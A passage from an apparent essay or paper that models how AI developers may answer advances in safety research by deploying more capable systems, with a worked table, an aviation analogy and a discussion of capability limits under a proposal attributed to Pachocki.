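This result doesn't depend on safety effort. If k is 1 and b is 2, the developer accepts a 50% risk however much safety work other people do, and uses each advance in safety to deploy a more capable system. A steeper curve makes the developer more cautious, but advances in safety still don't reduce the risk it accepts. If kb is 1 or less, the developer deploys the most capable system it can.

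If the developer also values survival without the new system, safety work can make things worse. When safety is poor, the developer is careful because it has a lot to lose. As safety improves, the gains from capability begin to outweigh that concern, and it accepts more risk. The table assumes that surviving without any new capability is worth as much to the developer as one unit of capability, with k = 1, b = 2 and a = 1. The last column adds a limit on capability, from a law or a shortage of compute.

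| Safety effort | Capability the developer chooses | Risk | Risk if capability can't exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 15 | 3 | 38% | 21% |
| 24 | 4 | 40% | 14% |

Without the limit, eight times as much safety work raises the risk from 25% to 40%. With the limit, more safety work reduces the risk once the developer reaches it. Aviation may have followed the same path. Early aircraft were so dangerous that few people flew, and making them safer at first led to more flights and therefore more crashes. Later improvements mostly saved lives, since pilots had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

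The case for funding safety research depends on whether the safety requirement rises with capability and whether developers respond to safety progress by building more capable systems. If the requirement is fixed, more capable systems are no more dangerous, so safety research keeps its full benefit. It also keeps its full benefit if developers are already going as fast as they can, which is plausible in a race where each would deploy anything it could build. If the requirement rises and developers are holding back because of the danger, safety progress may lead them to build more capable systems whose added danger cancels the benefit. Developers may respond less than the model implies, because they can't measure the risk well and take time to react to new safety results.

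Limiting capability protects the value of safety research under every rising curve and leaves it unchanged under a fixed requirement. But under Pachocki's proposal, developers could pass each limit once they reached a safety milestone, so a safety advance would let them build more capable systems sooner. If the milestones held risk constant, the added capability would completely offset the safety gain, as in the formula, but risk would stay at a level regulators chose instead of 1/(kb).
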